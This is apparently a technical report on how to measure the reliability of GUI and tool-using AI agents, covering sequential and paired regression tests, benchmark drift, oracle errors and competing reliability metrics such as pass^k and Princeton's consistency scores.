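One failure cancels about six successes. The agent passes after 20 successes in a row and fails after five failures in a row. On average, the sequential test takes about 54 runs whether the true success rate is 0.90 or 0.80. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for a rate of 0.80, but the paper's own formula gives 54.) A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 102, roughly twice as many.

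The full release procedure applies this test to each scenario, up to a maximum number of runs, and then compares the results with stored runs of the old version. Any failed scenario blocks the release, and an inconclusive one is left for a person to decide. The release goes ahead if every scenario passes and the tests have exercised enough of the agent's tools and possible paths.

The two steps don't work well together. The sequential test may stop after 20 runs because it has enough evidence about a fixed threshold, but 20 runs are far too few for the comparison with the old version. That comparison also assumes that the number of runs didn't depend on the results, which isn't true of a sequential test. Bhardwaj recommends a maximum of 30 runs per scenario for routine checks and calls this adequate for falls of 15 points or more, but with 30 runs of each version, the chance of detecting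 a fall from 0.90 to 0.75 is below one half.

### What the AgentAssay experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested the program on 7,605 runs of agents that call software tools, not GUI agents. The runs used five models and short scenarios in online shopping, customer support and code generation. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, compared with 100 in the fixed-size test.

Every run in that comparison succeeded, so the saving applies to an agent that never fails. The standard deviation of the 22 runs is zero, as expected when every sequence contains only successes. The method would save less with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, as calculated above. In a comparison of robot control programs, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential testing saved 25% to 35%.

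No success rate fell during the experiment, so the program had no regression to detect. Bhardwaj says tests with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation.

AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints" of the runs, which are sets of 14 numbers describing features such as the tools used, the number of steps and the length of the output. This method reported a change in behavior in 86% of comparisons, while ordinary pass/fail testing reported none. Every run still succeeded, so none of these changes was a regression in the sense used here, though a changed fingerprint can be a useful early warning.

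The advertised 100% saving comes from analysing stored runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this analysis can't show whether a new version has regressed, because no runs of that version exist yet.

*AgentEval* (2026) simulated harmful and harmless updates with agents that aren't limited to a screen. Its method scores each step of a run as well as the result. It detected 94% of the regressions, and 88% of its alarms were correct. In a pilot with real development teams, it raised 23 alarms, of which the researchers judged 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false.

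### Slower runs and changing environments

AgentAssay's runs took between 0.6 and 13 seconds on average, depending on the model, and cost at most a third of a cent. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra took 127 seconds and cost $0.71 per OSWorld task at its extra-high reasoning setting, and took 914 seconds and cost $7.39 per OSWorld 2.0 task at its high setting. At those rates, running each version 199 times, one run after another, would take about 14 hours and cost about $280 on OSWorld tasks, or take about 101 hours and cost about $2,900 on OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

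Testers can shorten the wait by running tasks on many machines in parallel. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports running all 361 OSWorld tasks ten times in just under 16 hours, although each attempt at a task took about 15 minutes on average. Parallel testing reduces the number of runs that sequential testing can save, because a tester who starts 50 runs together can't use the first results to decide whether to start the rest. A sequential test designed for batches still helps, but it can stop only between batches.

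Drift in the tasks is harder to deal with. Bhardwaj suggests storing the old version's runs and reusing them as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs each comparison needs. This works if only the agent has changed, but on live websites the tasks change too. In *WebFovea* (2026), 13 of 100 live-site tasks had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition, and 16 sites couldn't be reached from the researchers' network. An agent tested in March and its successor tested in June may therefore differ in score only because the sites have changed.

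*EverydayBench* (2026) measured drift by judging the same recorded runs again after 20 and 30 days. The agent's answers were fixed, so any change in score had to come from the websites or from variation in the AI judge.

*Back to Basics* (2026) repaired WebVoyager by removing 107 of its 643 tasks and moving the dates in 64 others forward by three years, so its results are no longer comparable with those on the full set. Repairs can also make individual tasks easier. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one company changed a task to ask for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

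The safest comparison is to run both versions of the agent in the same period, in random order, so that a site change or a slow server affects both equally. If the app changed instead, the tester needs to keep the old release and run the same agent on both releases. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) does this with six desktop programs, including Blender and LibreOffice Writer. Its scripts check the file the agent saves, so the same task and script work on different releases.

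### Comparing versions task by task

Some tasks are much harder than others, so if each version runs on a different sample of tasks, chance differences in task difficulty affect the comparison. Running both versions on the same tasks removes this source of variation. McNemar's test then uses only the tasks where the two versions' outcomes differ.

Let g be the net fall in the success rate and d the share of tasks with different outcomes. With one run per task and version, the number of tasks needed at 5% significance and 80% power is about

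n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²)]² / g²

The table applies this to a fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

| Only the old version succeeds | Only the new version succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | 202 |
| 12% | 2% | 108 |
| 10% | 0% | 77 |

The top row describes an agent that is equally likely to succeed on every task, with independent runs. Pairing does not reduce the number of runs needed to test this agent. The bottom row describes an agent that always succeeds or always fails on a given task, and here pairing reduces the number of runs by more than 60%. Testing for regressions therefore takes fewer runs when an agent's results on each task are more consistent.

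*PACE* (2026) combines pairing with early stopping. It was designed to accept improvements, but a tester can reverse it to look for regressions. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, say, half of it on each task where the outcomes differ. The stake grows by half if only the old version succeeded and shrinks by half if only the new one did. If the agent hasn't got worse, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks. It passes 20 if only the old version solves each of the first eight tasks where the outcomes differ.

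A team may have to repeat the whole benchmark to detect a small change. With the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found in coding agents, detecting a two-point change takes about nine complete runs of each version, and detecting a one-point change takes about 36.

Using fewer tasks makes a regression harder to tell from run-to-run variation. *cua-speedrun* selected 50 OSWorld tasks that rank agents in nearly the same order as the full set and cut testing time by 85%. But 50 tasks run once per version are too few for even the bottom row of the table. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) found that a subset can estimate a changing agent's overall score, but didn't measure whether a subset can detect regressions.

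### Frozen and newly drawn test sets

Comparing two versions of an agent task by task requires testing both on the same tasks with the same perturbations. If one version is tested with a dark theme and the next with German labels, the scores can't show which version is better. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore freezes each benchmark release, including the tasks, websites, code and machine images. Any correction creates a new release, and only scores from the same release are comparable.

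A frozen test set becomes less useful as developers fix the failures they see in it, because some fixes work only on its tasks or colour scheme. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured this kind of overfitting with coding agents that improved a program using one year's data. The gains were two thirds smaller on data from a later year.

Newly drawn tasks and perturbations can show whether an improvement is specific to the frozen set, but a new draw may be easier or harder than the last one, so a team needs to run both the old and the new version on it. Suppose an update raises success from 80% to 88% on the frozen set and from 78% to 79% on a fresh one. Much of the 8-point gain may then be specific to the frozen set, although the fresh set needs enough tasks to rule out chance. A team can use the frozen set for every release and a fresh draw less often, keeping each draw secret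 until the new version is final.

### When the agent is testing an app

Besides testing GUI agents, developers use them to test apps, as Meituan does. A failed run may then come from the agent's mistake rather than a defect in the app, which is what the developer wants to find. *GUITester* (2026), for example, found that agents sometimes reported pages as defective when they were only slow, taking six or seven seconds to load.

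A feature works if at least one proper route leads to the expected result. A successful run demonstrates such a route, but a failed run rules out only the route the agent took. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiagEval*, therefore investigate each failed run before blaming the app. A language model reads the record of the run, picks a point to restart from and suggests a likely cause. The agent then tries up to three probes per round:

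- an alternative action, if it may have clicked the wrong thing or misunderstood the page
- a wider view, such as scrolling or opening a menu, if it may have missed something
- a repetition, if the app or network may have been unstable

If a probe succeeds, the feature passes. If a probe fails, DiagEval raises a suspicion score that starts at 0.5, and it reports the app as defective when the score reaches 0.7. Under the published settings, one failed repetition is enough because it raises the score to 0.71, and so are any two failed probes.

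DiagEval's settings give a failed repetition too much weight, at least in general, as evidence that the agent was not at fault. They assume that 40% of repetitions fail when the agent was at fault, but when Hong and colleagues simply reran such cases, 67% failed again in one dataset and 83% in the other. Repetitions may be more informative when the software seems unstable, which is mainly when DiagEval uses them.

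The researchers tested DiagEval on two sets of web-app checks with known answers. The agent used Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

| | No diagnosis | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDevJudge-Unit, 502 cases: accuracy | 69.9% | 76.1% | 78.3% |
| Working features reported as defective | 114 | 62 | 46 |
| Real defects reported | 186 | 166 | 160 |
| Cost per case | $0.07 | $0.12 | $0.15 |
| RealDevBench, 429 cases: accuracy | 65.0% | 78.6% | 81.6% |
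| Working features reported as defective | 132 | 70 | 50 |
| Real defects reported | 73 | 69 | 62 |
| Cost per case | $0.11 | $0.18 | $0.23 |

Without diagnosis, 64% of the defects reported on RealDevBench were false alarms. Two rounds of diagnosis with DiagEval reduced this to 45%, which is still nearly one false alarm for every real defect. They also wrongly dismissed 11 of the 73 real defects that the agent had originally reported, and 26 of 186 on WebDevJudge-Unit. DiagEval never re-examines a pass, so it can't find defects the agent missed. A team that would rather check false alarms than release a bug may prefer one round.

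The advantage over plain repetition depends on the dataset. On WebDevJudge-Unit, one round corrected 45.6% of the false alarms, while two reruns corrected 28.1%. On RealDevBench, one round corrected 47.0%, only one more case than two reruns did. The probes that widened the agent's view contributed most, which suggests many false alarms came from features off the screen or inside a closed menu.

### Reusing a checking program

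Hundreds of runs need an automatic checking program, and writing a new one for every starting state would be slow. The AgentProofBench experiments by Ning and colleagues, described above, suggest that the same program can usually be reused across starting states. Of the 172 programs that judged every prepared result correctly in the original state, 163 still did so after a relevant change to that state.

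Errors from the nine programs that broke would have looked like regressions or false successes. In one task, the instruction named Elena. Two of the programs had stored the original Elena's account number, so they rejected every correct result when the name referred to a different user.

Writing new programs for the changed state helped only a little. Of 192 new programs, 172 were fully correct, compared with 164 of the 192 reused ones, and the difference in average accuracy wasn't significant. Reuse also saves time and money. A program took about 0.6 seconds to check a result, compared with 21 seconds for an AI judge, and typically recovered the cost of writing it after ten to twelve checks.

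Testing the program on prepared results from the new state is a better safeguard than rewriting it. In a further experiment, 44 programs each determined when an agent's work was ready to deliver, starting from two saved points. Of the 33 programs that made no errors on prepared results from the new state, 32 led to correct deliveries from both points, compared with one of the 11 that made errors. These agents used programming interfaces, but a stored name or account number would cause the same error in a check on a graphical app.

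## How the three kinds of evidence fit together

When an agent starts failing after a vendor redesigns an app, the agent may be erratic on every design, it may have trouble with the new one, or the oracle may be marking correct work on the new design as failed. Repeating runs, changing the interface and auditing the oracle's verdicts help a tester tell these explanations apart. Most of the main experiments do only one or two of these.

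| Experiment | What varies | What stays fixed | Runs per condition | Metric | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, OSWorld | Nothing, or one suspected cause at a time | Task and checking script | 3, or 10 in one test | pass^k | Scripts that inspect the final state |
| Ullrich and colleagues, OpenApps | Look and content of six apps | Task, app functions, model | 3 seeds per task | Success by version, and its spread | Comparison of the full stored state |
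| Wu and colleagues, RealGUINoise | 42 kinds of disturbance | Task, model, harness | 3 | Relative loss in pass@3 | GPT-5.5 as judge |
| Chen and Wang, ChronotopeGym | Whether the screen and the task keep changing | Task, model | 100 seeds | Success rate | State when the action arrives |
| Dong and colleagues, audit of failures | Who judges the run | The recorded run | 1 | Share of wrong verdicts | AI judges and people |
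| Bhardwaj, AgentAssay | Version of the agent | Scenario | 22 on average, or 100 | Change in success rate | Pass/fail check |

### What each design can support

In the repeated OSWorld runs, Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 36% of the tasks ten times out of ten. That doesn't show whether it could solve them on a desktop that looks different. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case. They recorded the actions from a leading model's successful runs and wrote a one-megabyte script that repeats them without reading the screen.

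| | Leading model | Blind script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld, a phone benchmark | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

DigiWorld, the researchers' own set of 15 simulated phone apps, changes the stored data, theme and opening screen between runs. The other two benchmarks start each task from the same state every time.

On a fixed benchmark, the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k. If the model solves a task with probability p and the researchers make k attempts, they get at least one successful recording to keep with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and that recording always works if nothing in the environment varies. The script would also solve the same tasks on every run, so its pass^k would equal its single-run score. A few runs on changed versions of an app can distinguish an agent that reads the screen from one that has memorised the clicks,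 but a high pass^k on one version can't, since both agents could achieve it.

The 71.1% result also suggests that small differences in timing and screen content on OSWorld seldom break a fixed sequence of clicks. If so, much of the variation between an agent's runs comes from how the model reacts to those differences.

OpenApps and RealGUINoise change the conditions the agent faces, and both found large average losses. UI-TARS fell from 41% to 5% under a dark theme, and disturbances reduced seven agents' pass@3 by 13.8% to 78.6%. Three runs per condition are too few to show much about why an agent failed a particular task. RealGUINoise's losses also depend on its judge, GPT-5.5, which agreed with people on 94.4% of success verdicts in a pilot study. Disagreement on the other 5.6% matters little for a loss of 78.6%, but it could noticeably change a loss of 13.8% if the judge makes more mistakes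 on disturbed runs than on clean ones.

ChronotopeGym is better at identifying a cause. One of its agents succeeded in 96% of Replay runs and 29% of Live runs, and the only possible explanation for that drop is that the task keeps changing while the agent responds. However, 100 seeds of one small task don't measure how often ordinary software changes while an agent is responding.

The audit by Dong and colleagues found that 15.3% of recorded failures came from wrong verdicts or broken tasks. This is evidence about the benchmarks and only indirectly about the agents. AgentAssay can compare two versions of an agent on the scenarios it runs, but if the agent and the app change together, a lower score doesn't show which change caused it.

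### One task, four versions, three agents

Suppose a sales team tests three agents by having them note in a customer's record that the customer wants a call at 2:30 PM. Each agent attempts this task five times on each of four versions of the app.

Agent A sometimes leaves the page before saving, in every version. Agent B works perfectly except when the labels are in German, when it usually opens the wrong record. Agent C never makes a mistake. With German labels it usually writes the time as "14:30", which is correct, but the checking script accepts only "2:30 PM".

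| Successes in 5 runs | Default | Dark theme | Extra customers | German labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 of 20 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 of 20 |
| Agent C, as scored | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 of 20 |
| Agent C, after an audit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 of 20 |

A team that repeats the task only on the default version will prefer B, while a team that compares the agents on their worst versions will prefer A. The two agents tie on average over all four versions.

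Some of these differences are much firmer than others. For a single task and version, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works tolerably well with few runs. If p̂ is the observed success rate in R runs and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

[p̂ + z²/2R ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²)] / (1 + z²/R)

Five successes in five runs give an interval from 0.57 to 1.00, four give 0.38 to 0.96, and one gives 0.04 to 0.62. The simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width for five successes in five runs, as if success were certain.

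B's lead on the default version is therefore weak evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 passes five runs in a row 33% of the time. The evidence that B has trouble with German is much stronger. If all four versions were equally hard for B, its four failures would all fall on the same version only 0.4% of the time.

More runs wouldn't separate B from C, because the script would keep rejecting "14:30". Someone has to read the failed runs, which takes minutes with four failures per agent. It makes sense to do this before rerunning the tests, since the remedies differ. A needs a check that the record was saved, B needs training or a ban on German screens, and C needs a better script.

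### How to spend a fixed number of runs

A real test covers many tasks, and the team has to divide its runs between new tasks, more versions and repeats. Let T be the number of tasks, V the number of versions of each task, and R the number of runs on each version. If the tasks are a random sample, and so are the versions of each task, the variance of the average success rate is

variance = t/T + v/(T × V) + r/(T × V × R)

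Here t is the variance between tasks, v the variance between versions of the same task, and r the variance between runs of one task on one version. T × V × R is the total number of runs, so the last term is the same however the team divides that total among tasks, versions and repeated runs. The first two terms shrink only with more tasks or more versions.

The table shows five ways to divide 400 runs on an imaginary agent with an average success rate of 70%, using t = 0.10, v = 0.05 and r = 0.06. The last column leaves out t/T, which is right if the team cares only about the tasks it tested.

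| Tasks × versions × runs | Standard error, all similar tasks | Standard error, these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 × 1 | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 × 4 × 1 | 3.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 × 20 × 1 | 7.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 × 4 × 5 | 7.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 × 1 × 20 | 8.7 points | 5.1 points |

Adding repeats is the least efficient way to make the estimated average more precise. It can also lead testers to overstate their precision. Treating the 20 × 4 × 5 design as 400 independent trials would give a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 7.6, and the resulting 95% interval would contain the true value only about 45% of the time.

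To avoid this, D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap. For each app, they draw tasks at random from the results, with replacement, then versions of those tasks, then runs on those versions, and recompute the score. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the scores gives the interval. The apps, which have equal weight, stay fixed because the benchmark's designers chose them deliberately.

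The formula underestimates the standard error if every task uses the same few versions. A dark theme that worsens an agent's performance on nearly every task, as it did for UI-TARS, shifts the whole average. The variance from such shared effects shrinks only as V increases. If that variance were 0.01 for a single version and the team used four versions, the standard error would be at least five percentage points, even with thousands of tasks.

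Running each task once per version gives the best estimate of the average but, as in Park and colleagues' phone test, can't be used to explain a failure. One run is also too few to calculate pass^5, which needs at least five runs of the same task on the same version.

A team with 400 runs could therefore work in two stages. It could first run 100 tasks once on each of three versions and read the records of the failures to catch oracle errors. It could then use the remaining 100 runs to repeat 25 of the 300 task-version combinations four times each. If a combination that failed once fails all four repeats, its true success rate is unlikely to be above about 53%. To attribute the failures to the version, the team also needs to repeat the same task on the default version. *ENVS* makes this comparison easy because it adds its interruptions to OSWorld without changing the tasks or the checking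 scripts.

Some of the 25 should be combinations that passed, since a pass can also be luck. The repeats should stay out of the main average, because if the team reran mostly failures and counted the new successes, the score would rise even though the agent hadn't improved.

### Different meanings of reliability

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define reliability as success in every run of a task. Ullrich and colleagues call success across app versions a dimension of reliability. Wu and colleagues measure reliability with pass@3, although it counts a task as passed even if only one of three runs succeeds.

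D'Oro and colleagues object to any use of pass@k for GUI agents. The measure comes from code generation, where a failed attempt has no lasting effects and a test can pick out the program that works. A failed GUI run may already have changed a record or sent a message. The objection is weaker where failed attempts are easy to undo.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" most broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The Princeton researchers surveyed safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems, and divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their "consistency" is closest to what this report's earlier sections call reliability.

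In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, what requests an agent will receive or what conditions it should work under. They offer their metrics as working measures, not as a new definition.

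Under the older definition, success on the default version and success over a mixture of versions are both reliabilities, but under different stated conditions. A firm that uses one app knows far more about its conditions than a benchmark designer does, because it can count how many of its users have German labels. B succeeds more often than A overall unless German screens make up more than a quarter of the work.

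### Princeton's metrics and results

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from spring 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code, and the part of τ-bench they used has 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the current scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

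| | What the metrics cover | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Success kept after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score combining both | 0.43–0.84 |
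| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | 0.77–1.00 |

The overall score, which is the average of the first three rows, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rising accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

Part of that result comes from the way they measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)². Over five runs, the score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four succeed or only one does. (An earlier version of the formula, since corrected, gave every split result 0.) The researchers wanted a measure that doesn't simply follow accuracy, and the least accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.80 while the most accurate scores 0.85. An agent that improved from always failing to always succeeding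 would show no gain, so someone deciding whether to use an agent would learn more from pass^5.

The score also depends on the number of runs, so scores based on different numbers aren't comparable. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should get 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly.

Oracle errors affect some of these metrics more than others. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so only 26 remain. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and nearly always improved predictability, but it didn't reliably improve consistency or robustness. If all five runs fail because the answer key is wrong, their outcomes are still identical, so the consistency score is 1.

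### Whether the robustness ceiling applies to GUI agents

Eight of the 15 agents score a perfect 1.00 for tool faults, and scores for changed data formats range from 0.82 to 1.00. The range is lower for reworded instructions, from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues say that their faults and format changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

The fault test is also milder than it sounds. The program injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it retries the call itself up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an error reaches the agent in about 2% of calls. In a run with ten calls, the chance that no error reaches the agent is 81%.

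When Kara and colleagues tested agents with faulty web connections, an instruction to reload the page restored nearly all the success lost to network errors on WebVoyager. A harness that retries automatically can make almost any agent look robust to temporary faults, which is useful to its owner but isn't evidence about the model.

The format changes rename data fields or rewrite dates, but they don't move buttons or cover them with pop-ups. The closest GUI equivalent is a cosmetic change, which gives similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept about 94% of its original success rate on the altered OSWorld desktops. Larger changes reduced success much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 64% of its success rate when the Android apps were replaced, and the agents in RealGUINoise kept between 21% and 86% of their pass@3. The ceiling may therefore hold for strong agents facing cosmetic changes, but it doesn't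 apply to GUI robustness in general.

### One score or several

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines its reliability measures in a single function, R(k, ε, λ), which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs when the tester rewords the instruction to degree ε and makes tools fail at rate λ. The volume under the surface of this function is one overall score for the agent.

The argument for testing the three together is that they interact. An agent may behave consistently under ordinary conditions but erratically when a tool fails, and separate tests of repetition and faults would miss this. A single score also helps a buyer who has to choose one product.

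The experiment behind the surface is small, with 20 tasks for agents that call software tools, two runs per condition, and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Rewording lowered Gemini's successes from 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) to 141 (88.1%). Gupta also concludes that a simple agent design is more robust than one that reviews its own failures, with volumes of 0.900 and 0.875. Under the heaviest rewording tested, the simple design succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and the other in 69, a difference that chance could easily produce. The volume's definition covers ε and λ up to 1, but the experiment tested values only up to 0.2.

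A combined score also depends on how its parts are weighted. On the default version, Princeton's formula gives agent A an outcome consistency of 0.36 and agent B 1.00. Robustness, calculated as success on the three changed versions divided by success on the default, is 1.00 for A and 0.73 for B. The plain average is 0.68 for A and 0.87 for B, and A scores higher only if robustness has more than about 71% of the weight. A German office could not tell from the average that B fails there four times in five.

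The top of the tracker's own ranking is just as sensitive. Its first three agents have overall scores of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85. Based on the published figures, the first and third agents would swap places if consistency counted only outcomes, and not the order of actions or the cost, though all three scores would be within about 0.01 of one another.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare but severe harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports every metric separately instead of combining any of them, and has the tester set a minimum for each before the runs begin.

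Separate scores, each with a required minimum, are better for most GUI agents because erratic behaviour, a weakness on one version and a faulty script need different repairs. A combined score makes sense when a firm knows how common each condition is and how much harm each failure does, because it can then base the weights on that knowledge. Testers can still vary several conditions at once, as Gupta does, as long as they publish the result for each combination.

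Testing whether an agent meets a minimum success rate on each version takes enough runs to give a reliable result. Suppose the sales team requires at least four successes in five runs on every version. Agent A, with a true success rate of 0.8, would meet that requirement on any one version 74% of the time but on all four only 30% of the time. If the team lowered the minimum to three in five, A would pass on all four versions 79% of the time, but an agent with a true rate of 0.6 would also pass 22% of the time.
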